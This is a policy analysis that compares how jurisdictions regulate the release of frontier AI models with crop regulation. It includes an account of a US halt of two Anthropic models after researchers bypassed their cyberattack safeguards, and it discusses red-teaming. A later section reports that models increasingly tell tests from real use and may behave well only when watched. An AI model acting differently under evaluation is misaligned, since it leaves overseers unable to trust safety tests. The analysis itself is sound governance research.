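Developers of these models must test them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Most of these developers have signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that explains how to comply. Under *Article 55*, a developer that has not signed must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

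Before placing a model on the market, signatories must give a Safety and Security Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that the report covers the model's characteristics, the developer's assessment of systemic risks and the steps it took to reduce them. Those steps might include filtering the training data or widening access in stages. The developer repeats the process before any significant update, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

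A model report resembles the dossier on MON 810 maize, but the developer does not have to wait for a decision on it. Nobody may plant a modified maize in the EU until the EU authorises it. The AI Office can read a model report and ask questions, but the developer may release the model before the Office responds. Under the Code, each signatory also decides for itself whether the remaining risk is acceptable, using criteria it set in advance.

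The Code even has a kind of comparator, since signatories need not follow its security commitment for a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download. This is sensible because thieves would gain little, but it also means that one company's open-weight release can lower the security that other signatories have to provide under the Code.

The rules apply to companies outside the EU, and they cover most ways of offering a model as well as some internal uses. The European Commission's *General FAQ* counts hosted access, downloads, cloud services and integration into an application as placing a model on the market. It also counts running a model internally in a process essential to a service for customers.

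### What the Commission can do about a dangerous model

The Commission has had enforcement powers over these models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

Under *Article 92*, the AI Office can also test a model itself if the documents are not enough to establish whether the developer complied, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026) sets out how much access it may require, which can include the weights, the source code and every kind of access the developer's own employees have. The Commission may also make the developer switch off any logs that would reveal what the evaluators tried. EFSA's reviewers had much less to work with, since they relied mainly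 on studies the applicant had commissioned.

If an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, Article 93 lets the Commission request that the developer reduce it. The Commission may also request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Before the Commission makes a request, the AI Office can open a dialogue with the developer, and the Commission can make any promises from the developer legally binding.

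The implementing regulation gives the Commission a power closer to a veto. Where there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission may order interim measures, which can include keeping a model off the market. Before doing so, it must also make a preliminary finding that the developer has broken the Act. A developer could challenge such an order in court, because the Act provides only for requesting measures, and the Commission added the power to order them in a procedural regulation. American and English courts have struck down rules on engineered organisms because of how officials made the rules.

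None of these powers can retrieve an open-weight model once people have copied it, but the Commission could still fine the developer and stop it from distributing the model further.

So far the Commission has publicly used only its milder powers. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The requests followed several hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Asked by a journalist on 11 September about the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission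 could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". The Commission had not publicly raised the possibility of a recall over specific incidents before (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). No recall order is publicly known.

The AI Office says it prefers technical talks with developers and will use its formal powers where talks are not enough (European Commission, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*). It may have to rely on talks, because its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A unit of that size will depend heavily on what developers send it, as many national biosafety offices do.

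Shortly before enforcement began, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act but left this part almost unchanged. It postponed duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, and added two prohibited practices, but it rolled back nothing already in force, according to an independent guide also called *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The Commission's edition of the Act marks no changes to the articles on the threshold, notification, evaluation or recall.

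### Three American states

The American laws written specifically for frontier models come from the states. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows on 1 January 2027, according to KPMG. The governor of Illinois signed a third law in July 2026.

SB 53 covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, ten times the EU's threshold, so the company in the example has to comply. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, roughly the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. By the day they release a new model, they must also publish a report summarising their risk assessment and how far outside evaluators took part. They have 15 days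 to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

SB 53 does not limit how much risk a model may pose. California can seek up to $1 million per violation if a developer fails to publish a required document, makes false statements or ignores its own framework. It cannot use SB 53 against a developer that publishes a weak framework and follows it, however dangerous the model is.

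Supporters of SB 53 see disclosure as a way to learn enough to write better rules later. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends the law on these grounds. The law relies on companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, because they hold much of the technical expertise, while government bodies check their claims. The report acknowledges that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation, and until that happens the state will rely more on the companies' word than on its own checks.

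In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill that would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the text closer to California's, according to Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, and the final law has no such bar. It creates an oversight office and gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident after determining that one has occurred, according to Intelligibberish's *AI Regulation Tracker* (2026).

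Illinois added a requirement that large developers undergo an independent audit every year. Von Kries and Winter found that applicants for EU crop approvals often failed to meet requirements for evidence, and an outside auditor could catch similar failures by AI developers. However, the audit is for compliance, so an auditor can establish whether a company did what it promised but can learn much less about whether the promises were adequate.

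The three laws are otherwise nearly identical. OpenAI has endorsed them as the basis of a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. A developer that satisfies all three can do most of the compliance work once, as seed companies did when they reused one set of studies in several countries. The Trump administration has opposed state regulation of AI and tried to pre-empt it, so this arrangement may not last.

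### Thirty days for the federal government

President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June 2026. It applies to "covered frontier models", which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) identifies by their ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. The test is classified, so a developer has to ask the government whether its model is covered, even though it can count the operations in a training run itself. The order has no equivalent test for biological or chemical weapons.

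A developer that takes part gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together to help protect critical infrastructure. If the company in the example wanted banks and utilities to have the model on 1 April 2027, it would give officials access as early as 2 March. Public release comes later, and the order sets no timetable for it.

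The order describes all this as voluntary and states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

According to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, officials had 60 days to design the detailed framework, and on 3 August a White House official confirmed that it was final but did not describe its contents. The White House previewed it to selected technology companies. *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 25 organisations from the left and right then asked for the framework to be published. They argued that secrecy favours the largest developers, because the preview had mostly left out smaller and open-source companies. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner described it as de facto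 licensing.

The main reason to call it a licence is how officials have behaved. OpenAI had already limited a model at the administration's request that June, and the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to another. After that, a company may reasonably doubt that it can refuse a voluntary review without consequences. It also needs officials to agree on which partners get early access. If they delay, it has no protection like the WTO's rule against undue delay, because the order creates no rights that a company can enforce in court.

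However, the order contains no penalty for staying out. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises the concern that the scheme could be too weak because major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks. Companies that sell to the government or depend on its goodwill may still feel unable to refuse, but a developer with no such ties could publish its weights without telling the government.

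Congress could replace this arrangement with a statute. The Congressional Research Service cites the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, which would require evaluation of certain AI models before deployment, and a discussion draft that includes security testing of frontier models. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill on 24 September to create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. These were still proposals in October.

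### Filing in China

China's rules come closest to the approval systems that most countries use for engineered crops. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services require a security assessment and a filing from any provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, regulators apply this to most chatbots open to the public. The provider submits its documents through the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and officials review them and test the service. Although this is legally a filing, the provider has to wait for a response and normally launches only after the filing goes through.

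A 2024 technical document, which later became the basis of a national standard, shows what the regulator looks for. It lists 31 risks, including threats to state power, discrimination, breaches of commercial ethics and violations of privacy. The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of harmless ones, so that a provider can't pass with a model that refuses everything.

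These standards are unusually concrete, and a developer knows in advance what score it needs. But most of them concern the content of a model's answers, so a model could pass even if it is very good at breaking into computers. The filing requirement also applies only to services offered to the public in mainland China. A Chinese company that only publishes weights for developers abroad may not need to file, even though an open-weight release is much harder to reverse than a chatbot launch.

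### South Korea and the United Kingdom

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its safety duties apply to the most advanced systems, for which the government set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life and report the results to the science ministry, but they do not need its permission to release a system. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

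The United Kingdom has no statute on releasing frontier models. Its AI Security Institute tests some models before release with their developers' agreement. This voluntary arrangement has produced some of the most detailed government testing anywhere, but a developer can refuse, and the institute cannot stop a release.

### The rules side by side

| | European Union | California | US federal order | China | South Korea |
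|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | Cyber capability in a classified test | A public service that could shape opinion | 10²⁶ operations |
| What the developer hands over | A notice and a model report | A public report on the model | Access to the model | A security assessment and access for testing | Results of its risk management |
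| When | Notice within two weeks, report before release | By the day of release | Up to 30 days before partners get access | Before public launch | No fixed point before release |
| Who decides on release | The developer | The developer | The developer, at least formally | The internet regulator | The developer |
| What official silence means | Release goes ahead | Release goes ahead | Release goes ahead, at least formally | No launch | Release goes ahead |
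| Power to stop a release | Interim orders, and requests to restrict, withdraw or recall | None in SB 53 | None in the order | Yes | Only orders to correct a violation |
| What becomes public | A list of models and some summaries | The framework and the report | Nothing required | A list of services that completed filing | No report on the model |

China's system is precautionary and close to the strong form, because the provider must produce the evidence before launch. But it focuses mainly on forbidden or harmful content, and much less on the dangers that led other governments to regulate frontier models.

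The EU's rules are precautionary in the weak form. The Commission can act on a well-founded concern without waiting for an injury, but it has to find the evidence and take the first step, and the model may be on sale in the meantime. The EU therefore treats a new frontier model much more leniently than a new genetically modified maize.

California's law is a disclosure rule, and the New York and Illinois laws are variations on it. These laws may produce the evidence for a precautionary rule, but they give officials no power to hold back a model because of what it might do. South Korea requires developers to take precautions but gives its ministry little power to impose additional ones.

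By its text, Executive Order 14409 is not precautionary either, because it lets the government examine a model but gives it no power to reject one. But the order left the government's existing powers intact, and ten days after Trump signed it, the administration used one of them, export control, to make Anthropic suspend a model.

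## What happened when the United States halted a released model?

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted organisations, which used it to find and fix weaknesses in software. Three days later the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to let any foreign national use either version, and the company switched both off for everyone.

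### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic had notified officials of the launch several times without hearing an objection, a source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). But officials were already uneasy about who had access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that the administration had approved a list of 111 trusted organisations for an earlier version, and that Anthropic later said it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. Anthropic cut off a telecoms company when officials asked, but the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

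Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Amazon's chief executive told the treasury secretary about it on 11 June. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early the next day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the company received a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat.

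A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. and took effect immediately. It covered foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including those on Anthropic's staff in the United States. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off access for Americans too.

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable 5 stayed offline. Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

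### Is answering a prompt an export?

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, which the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for something. BIS does not have to consult the public first. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says BIS has fairly regularly sent such letters about chips and chipmaking equipment bound for particular customers in China, but had never sent one this broad.

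The letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Regulations under that act let BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

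Both grounds apply only if using the model involves an export. American law counts the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Someone who receives a model's weights has clearly received the technology, but someone who prompts Fable 5 receives text while the weights stay on the servers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 BIS issued advisory opinions, still on its website, that treat remote access to cloud software as outside the export rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the rules to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not adequately cover it.

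One argument for the government is that a rival can send a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, so access may gradually transfer the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because the regulations exclude object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code.

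Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, offers a better argument that some answers might themselves be controlled technology if they contain information needed to build tools for cyberattacks. But this would justify stopping only those answers. To justify stopping all of them, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not catch the dangerous ones, which was the point in dispute.

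Rozenshtein called the legal basis plausible, but Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that it was "on very shaky legal ground". A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to have the order struck down, and Lutnick withdrew it a week later.

### How dangerous was the weakness?

Lutnick wrote that the models might reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not explain what those users would do with them. According to Fortune (2026), the White House adviser David Sacks said on social media that a trusted partner had shown how to bypass the safeguards, that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the administration had acted reluctantly.

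Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. It argued that no developer can make safeguards perfect, so recalling models over flaws of this size would stop nearly every new release. Anthropic later found in its own tests that several less capable models, including a Chinese open-weight one, could produce what Amazon had obtained from Fable 5.

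Many security specialists agreed. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the order, and SC Media counted 126 signatures within days. The signatories argued that the halt hurt defenders more than attackers, who could use other models. Katie Moussouris, a signatory who had read Amazon's findings, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. SC Media also quoted Zack Korman, who runs a security start-up and thought the letter contradicted itself. He pointed out that most defenders had never had access to Mythos.

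According to The Stack, a tester at Britain's AI Security Institute reported "substantial progress" on launch day towards a much broader bypass of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said on 30 June that nobody had yet completed such a bypass. Officials could reasonably have worried about this progress, but they did not cite it publicly.

### What users abroad lost

*The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports a British member of parliament's complaint that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5. The model had been available for only three days and Anthropic's older models still worked, so few of these users can have come to depend on it. Losing Mythos probably mattered more, because organisations were using it to find weaknesses before attackers did.

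Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiations, and the EU lost that access within days. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says that such restrictions also shut out safety institutes outside the United States, though Britain's had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. Britain and the EU asked for exemptions, and TechRepublic's *Anthropic Fable 5 Withdrawal Exposes Sovereign AI Risks* cites reports that Washington would not exempt Britain. The partial release of 26 June went only to organisations in the United States.

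European politicians responded by calling for models that no foreign government could switch off. Unlike in the crop disputes, where importing governments had kept products out, the exporting government withheld a model that its allies wanted, and the allies had no say in the decision.

### The terms for lifting the order

Lutnick's letter of 30 June listed three commitments from Anthropic: to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on standards for present and future releases, and to report malicious activity. The detailed terms are secret, as Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out. Lutnick also reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. He gave no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

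In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had trained a new filter that blocked the reported weakness in more than 99% of cases, but also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. It also promised officials expanded early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards. Such access was voluntary under Executive Order 14409, but Anthropic made the promise just after the government had shown it could take the models off the market.

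### Measured against the trade panels' tests

The tests that trade panels applied to Europe and Mexico did not bind the United States here, since the order did not concern pests or food and no country brought a trade case over it. They are still useful for judging a precautionary measure.

The Commerce Department published no risk assessment. Amazon's findings described a possible harm, much as Austria's butterfly studies did, but no public document estimates how likely attackers were to exploit the weakness or how much it would have added to their existing tools. Only Anthropic published a comparison with other models, and it had an obvious interest in the result. In an 18 June letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, four members of Congress from both parties asked for the technical evaluations behind the order and asked whether officials had held every model to the same standard.

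The gap may partly result from how the government divides this work. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* notes that BIS, which can restrict models, does not specialise in evaluating them. That work belongs to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has no power to impose restrictions. According to Anthropic, the center's researchers tested the original and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the United States faced the same difficulty as the EU, whose own scientists had contradicted the national bans. But officials may have had a classified assessment, and even very good safeguards may be too weak for a model this capable.

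The order also gave Anthropic little explanation, citing only a legal basis and a broad category of risk. The public learned even that only because reporters obtained the letter. Under the Cartagena Protocol, by contrast, a country that refuses modified seed must give its reasons and publish the decision.

The order best met the condition that precautionary measures be provisional. It applied "until further notice" and had no review date, but officials met Anthropic's staff almost daily, relaxed the controls after two weeks and withdrew them after 18 days. This is close to what the SPS Agreement requires of such measures. Austria, by contrast, kept its ban on T25 maize after the EU's scientists had found no new reason for it.

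The SPS Agreement also forbids measures that restrict trade more than necessary, and the order looks weakest on this point. Its legal grounds concerned a few countries' military intelligence services, but it covered every foreign national, including engineers at Anthropic who might have helped to fix the problem. Amazon had found the weakness in Fable 5, yet the order also covered Mythos 5, which only vetted organisations could use. Officials may have included Mythos 5 because they distrusted some of those organisations, but they could have asked Anthropic to remove them, as they had before. The exemptions of 26 June show that a narrower order was possible. In its defence, the government had first tried the milder step of asking Anthropic to act, and it says the company refused.

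### Eighteen days against four years

| | Europe's halt on modified crops | The US halt on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | June 1999 to August 2003 | 12 to 30 June 2026 |
| What stopped | New approvals | Use of two models already released |
| Who took responsibility | Nobody, and EU officials denied there was a halt | The commerce secretary |
| How approvals or access resumed | New labelling laws, then approvals by the Commission alone | A new filter and three commitments |

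Europe's halt lasted more than 80 times as long as the 18-day US halt, but models go out of date much faster than crops. If a model stays among the best for six months, 18 days is a tenth of that time. A tenth of a crop's ten-year EU approval is one year, so Europe's delay was still about four times as long after adjusting for this difference.

Having one official sign the order also helped, because Anthropic knew whom it had to satisfy. Seed companies faced a shifting group of governments that could each blame the others. But one official can also restore the controls without persuading anyone else.

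### Should a government have to explain itself first?

There is a good case for stopping a model quickly and explaining little. An attacker who learns of a weakness can use it the same day. Publishing the evidence would show attackers where to look, and announcing a shutdown in advance would encourage them to hurry. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* suggests that officials were also worried about who already had Mythos, and they may have been unable to reveal what they knew without exposing their sources. The developer also has a commercial interest in calling any flaw minor. Unlike a serious cyberattack, which can't be undone, a mistaken halt of a hosted model can be reversed by the government within days.

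The R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, objects that the order had no published criteria, left comparable models alone and set a precedent that could be used against any company that becomes inconvenient. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled it a supply chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. None of this proves that the order was a reprisal, but outsiders cannot rule it out without the evidence. Other developers also cannot tell which flaws would get a model halted. Halting one model did little for security if rival models had the same weakness, as Anthropic's tests indicated.

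The need for speed justified acting before explaining, but not explaining so little afterwards. Officials could have given Anthropic's engineers written evidence on the first day and briefed Congress in private, since the four members had offered to meet in a classified session. Once the new filter was in place, they could have published the standard they had applied. None of this would have delayed the shutdown. When asked in September whether he trusted Amodei, Lutnick said yes and explained, "They've done what we asked," according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026).

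## How far does a released model resemble a released organism?

The US government could halt Fable 5 within hours because Anthropic still held the weights. It could not halt the bentgrass in Oregon that way, or a model that people had already downloaded. So the lessons of crop regulation may hold for models whose weights are public and fail for models whose weights stay with the developer. The comparison can be useful even where it fails. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology, and points out that discovering why a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI is itself a lesson.

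### Spread and recall

A hosted model is a bit like a sterile plant in a locked greenhouse, since its owner can remove it at any time. Published weights are more like a fertile plant, because anyone with a copy can make more copies.

Weights do not spread by themselves, though, as pollen does on the wind. Somebody has to download them and pay for the computers that run them, so a government can put pressure on hosting websites and cloud companies. But an engineered gene may die out in the wild if it gives the plant no advantage, while a stored model does not become less capable over time.

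Hosted models can leak too. A rival can train its own model on a hosted model's answers, much as pollen carries a gene into a neighbour's field, and a thief can take the weights. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) argue in *An FDA for AI?* that a drug that fails its trials threatens hardly anyone, but an abandoned model remains dangerous if someone steals it.

The record on engineered crops supports stricter rules for releases that are harder to reverse, and this lesson applies well to models. A government can let a hosted model go on sale and watch what happens, but it has to decide about open weights before they are published. China's filing rule comes close to doing the opposite, because it covers public chatbots but may not cover weights that a company publishes for developers abroad.

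### Finding a comparator

Assessors compare modified maize with its unmodified parent, which differs from it by one or a few known genes. A new model may differ from its predecessor in every weight, so assessors cannot treat it as a familiar model with a few known changes.

The previous model can still serve as a comparator for abilities measured in both it and the new model, but it is a poor basis for predicting what the new model can do. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) gives scores from a test of how well Anthropic's models could substitute for its researchers. Mythos Preview scored 54.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Anyone extrapolating from those two scores would have expected no improvement, but a model that Anthropic had not released scored 62.8%.

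Tests of misuse often use people without the model as the baseline, rather than the model's predecessor. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test in which novices work through a simulation of the main steps of a biological attack, some with access to a model and some without. The difference in their success rates shows how much the model helps. The EU directive similarly requires a comparison of how farmers use a plant, as well as of its biology. The misuse test works even if abilities jump from one model to the next, because it does not depend on the predecessor.

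Comparing each model only with the last one could hide a large change. If each new model raises novices' success rate by 10% relative to the previous one, no single comparison looks alarming, but the rate more than doubles after eight releases (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14). The EU directive guards against this by requiring assessors to consider effects that build up across approvals. The comparator would still work for AI models if developers used a fixed baseline, such as what novices could do with no model.

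### Staged access

A model can move from internal use to selected partners, then to a public service and finally to open weights, roughly as an engineered organism moves from the greenhouse to field trials and then to the market. Staged release works better for models in one respect, because a developer can return to an earlier stage at any point before it publishes the weights.

But the first stage contains much less than a greenhouse does. A maize plant under glass has no effect on the maize outside, while a model in internal use can write code and do research. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, estimated that AI itself accounted for 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) discusses this estimate and puts the share below half after allowing for the extra computing power that the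 company would have given its researchers. Even the lower figure leaves room for a model to have large effects before anyone outside can use it, and a rule that begins at release would not cover those effects.

The partner stage has a different weakness, because developers choose partners who are trustworthy, which is like running a field trial where there are no pests. Vetted organisations also received versions of Mythos with fewer safeguards, so their use could show little about how well Fable 5's stronger safeguards would hold. Officials heard about Amazon's way around those stronger safeguards two days after the public release.

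The published text of Executive Order 14409 sets how long officials may have a model, but not what they must find out before partners get it. Von Kries and Winter found the same gap in EU crop law.

### People who intend harm

Assessors of engineered crops hardly consider deliberate misuse. They estimate quantities such as how many caterpillars will eat the pollen, which don't depend on anyone trying to cause harm. People who attack a model adapt to its safeguards, so the likelihood of harm depends partly on what the developer has done to prevent it and on who is trying to get around those safeguards.

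Carpenter and Ezell point out that drug regulators know most of what can go wrong, such as liver damage, and see it often enough to estimate its frequency, but nobody can yet do that for the worst harms from frontier models. Testers who deliberately try to make a model misbehave look for the disasters they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this testing to the stress tests that banks ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

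For misuse, crops may be the wrong precedent. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report for the think tank RAND, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering around the time of the Asilomar conference. Of the four, only genetic engineering in that period does not count as "dual use", meaning useful for both peaceful and hostile ends. Encryption looks like a better guide, and its record is discouraging. American export controls very likely limited the spread of strong encryption, but motivated users got it anyway. The controls also led engineers to build weaker "export-grade" options into technical standards, and in 2023 researchers were still finding security holes linked to that practice.

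Two crop regulations, the StarLink approval and India's refuge rule, relied on thousands of people to cooperate, and both failed through carelessness, without anyone meaning harm. Terms of use that forbid dangerous requests to a model also rely on users to cooperate, and some users deliberately try to break them.

### Tests that the subject can recognise

Unlike a plant in a field trial, a model may behave better because it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and Carpenter and Ezell had warned in 2024 that training might encourage a model to behave well only while someone is testing it. This undermines the main assumption of the step-by-step principle, that results at one stage are a guide to the next. Separately, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that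 the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

A clean test result is therefore weaker evidence of safety for a model than for a crop. Regulators would have to rely more on monitoring after release and on examining a model's internal workings, which Carpenter and Ezell suggest as a complement to testing behaviour.

Access to the underlying data matters at least as much for reviewers of AI models as it did for EFSA's reviewers of MON 810. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how far such access now extends. METR saw internal evidence and freely published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR kept the right to disclose this removal.

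That is better than relying on a company's word alone. But EFSA is a public body with a legal role in approvals, while METR was there by agreement with the company. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessors.

### The pace of replacement

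The EU approved MON 810 maize in 1998, and farmers were still growing it in 2024. The EU takes an average of 1,763 days to approve an engineered crop. If a model stays among the best for six months, an approval that slow would take nearly ten times as long.

A long dossier on one fixed product makes little sense when the product keeps changing. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, contrast medicines with banking. A drug that has left the factory seldom becomes riskier because of anything its maker does, but a safe financial product can become dangerous overnight through some failure by the bank behind it. They group frontier models with financial products, because developers keep changing the models and the software around them, and attackers keep finding new methods. Risk reports can also fall out of date quickly. For example, thezvi notes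 that Anthropic's August risk report covered events only up to 15 July, a lag that would have seemed fine a year earlier.

But continuous supervision needs staff. According to Carpenter and Ezell, American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, while the European Commission's unit for evaluating models had 36 staff when its powers took effect. There are far more banks than frontier developers, but the gap is still striking.

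Approving models quickly on the promise of later evidence would also be risky. By 2013, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to carry out follow-up studies on drugs that American regulators approved in 2008. Some of EFSA's recommendations on MON 810 were not carried out either.

### Computing power as a trigger

A threshold based on computing power, like a rule based on breeding technique, uses something measurable as a stand-in for danger. The strictness of such rules can fail to match the risk. The EU's old GMO law, for example, regulated gene editing more strictly than irradiation, although irradiation is no safer (Verfassungsblog, 2026).

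Computing thresholds now have an anomaly too, because they can miss models that advance the frontier. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, that count includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards. In a reply to that post, a commenter argues that the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, may still have used more.

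California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs of training compute would exclude smaller models. Anthropic supported that figure as a starting point, but since June it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers, which is also the EU's figure. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) attributes this to Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who also said that the higher threshold alone had left out an incident involving Hugging Face, a website that distributes models. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers because the company believes it trains more efficiently.

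The lower figure will also go out of date. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the published methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. At a fixed budget, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better model design made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or nearly a doubling every year. At that rate, lowering a threshold to a tenth offsets less than four years of progress. Their experiments used only 10¹⁹ operations and covered only the first stage of training, so the exact rate may differ for frontier models.

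Ball and Ramakrishnan also doubt that anyone can easily count the operations. Should a developer include the computing power it used to generate training data, or a failed run it restarted? If a model goes on learning after release, does all its use count as training? How should a developer count the operations for a small model designed by a much larger one? Two American states could answer these questions differently, so the same model could be covered in one and not in the other.

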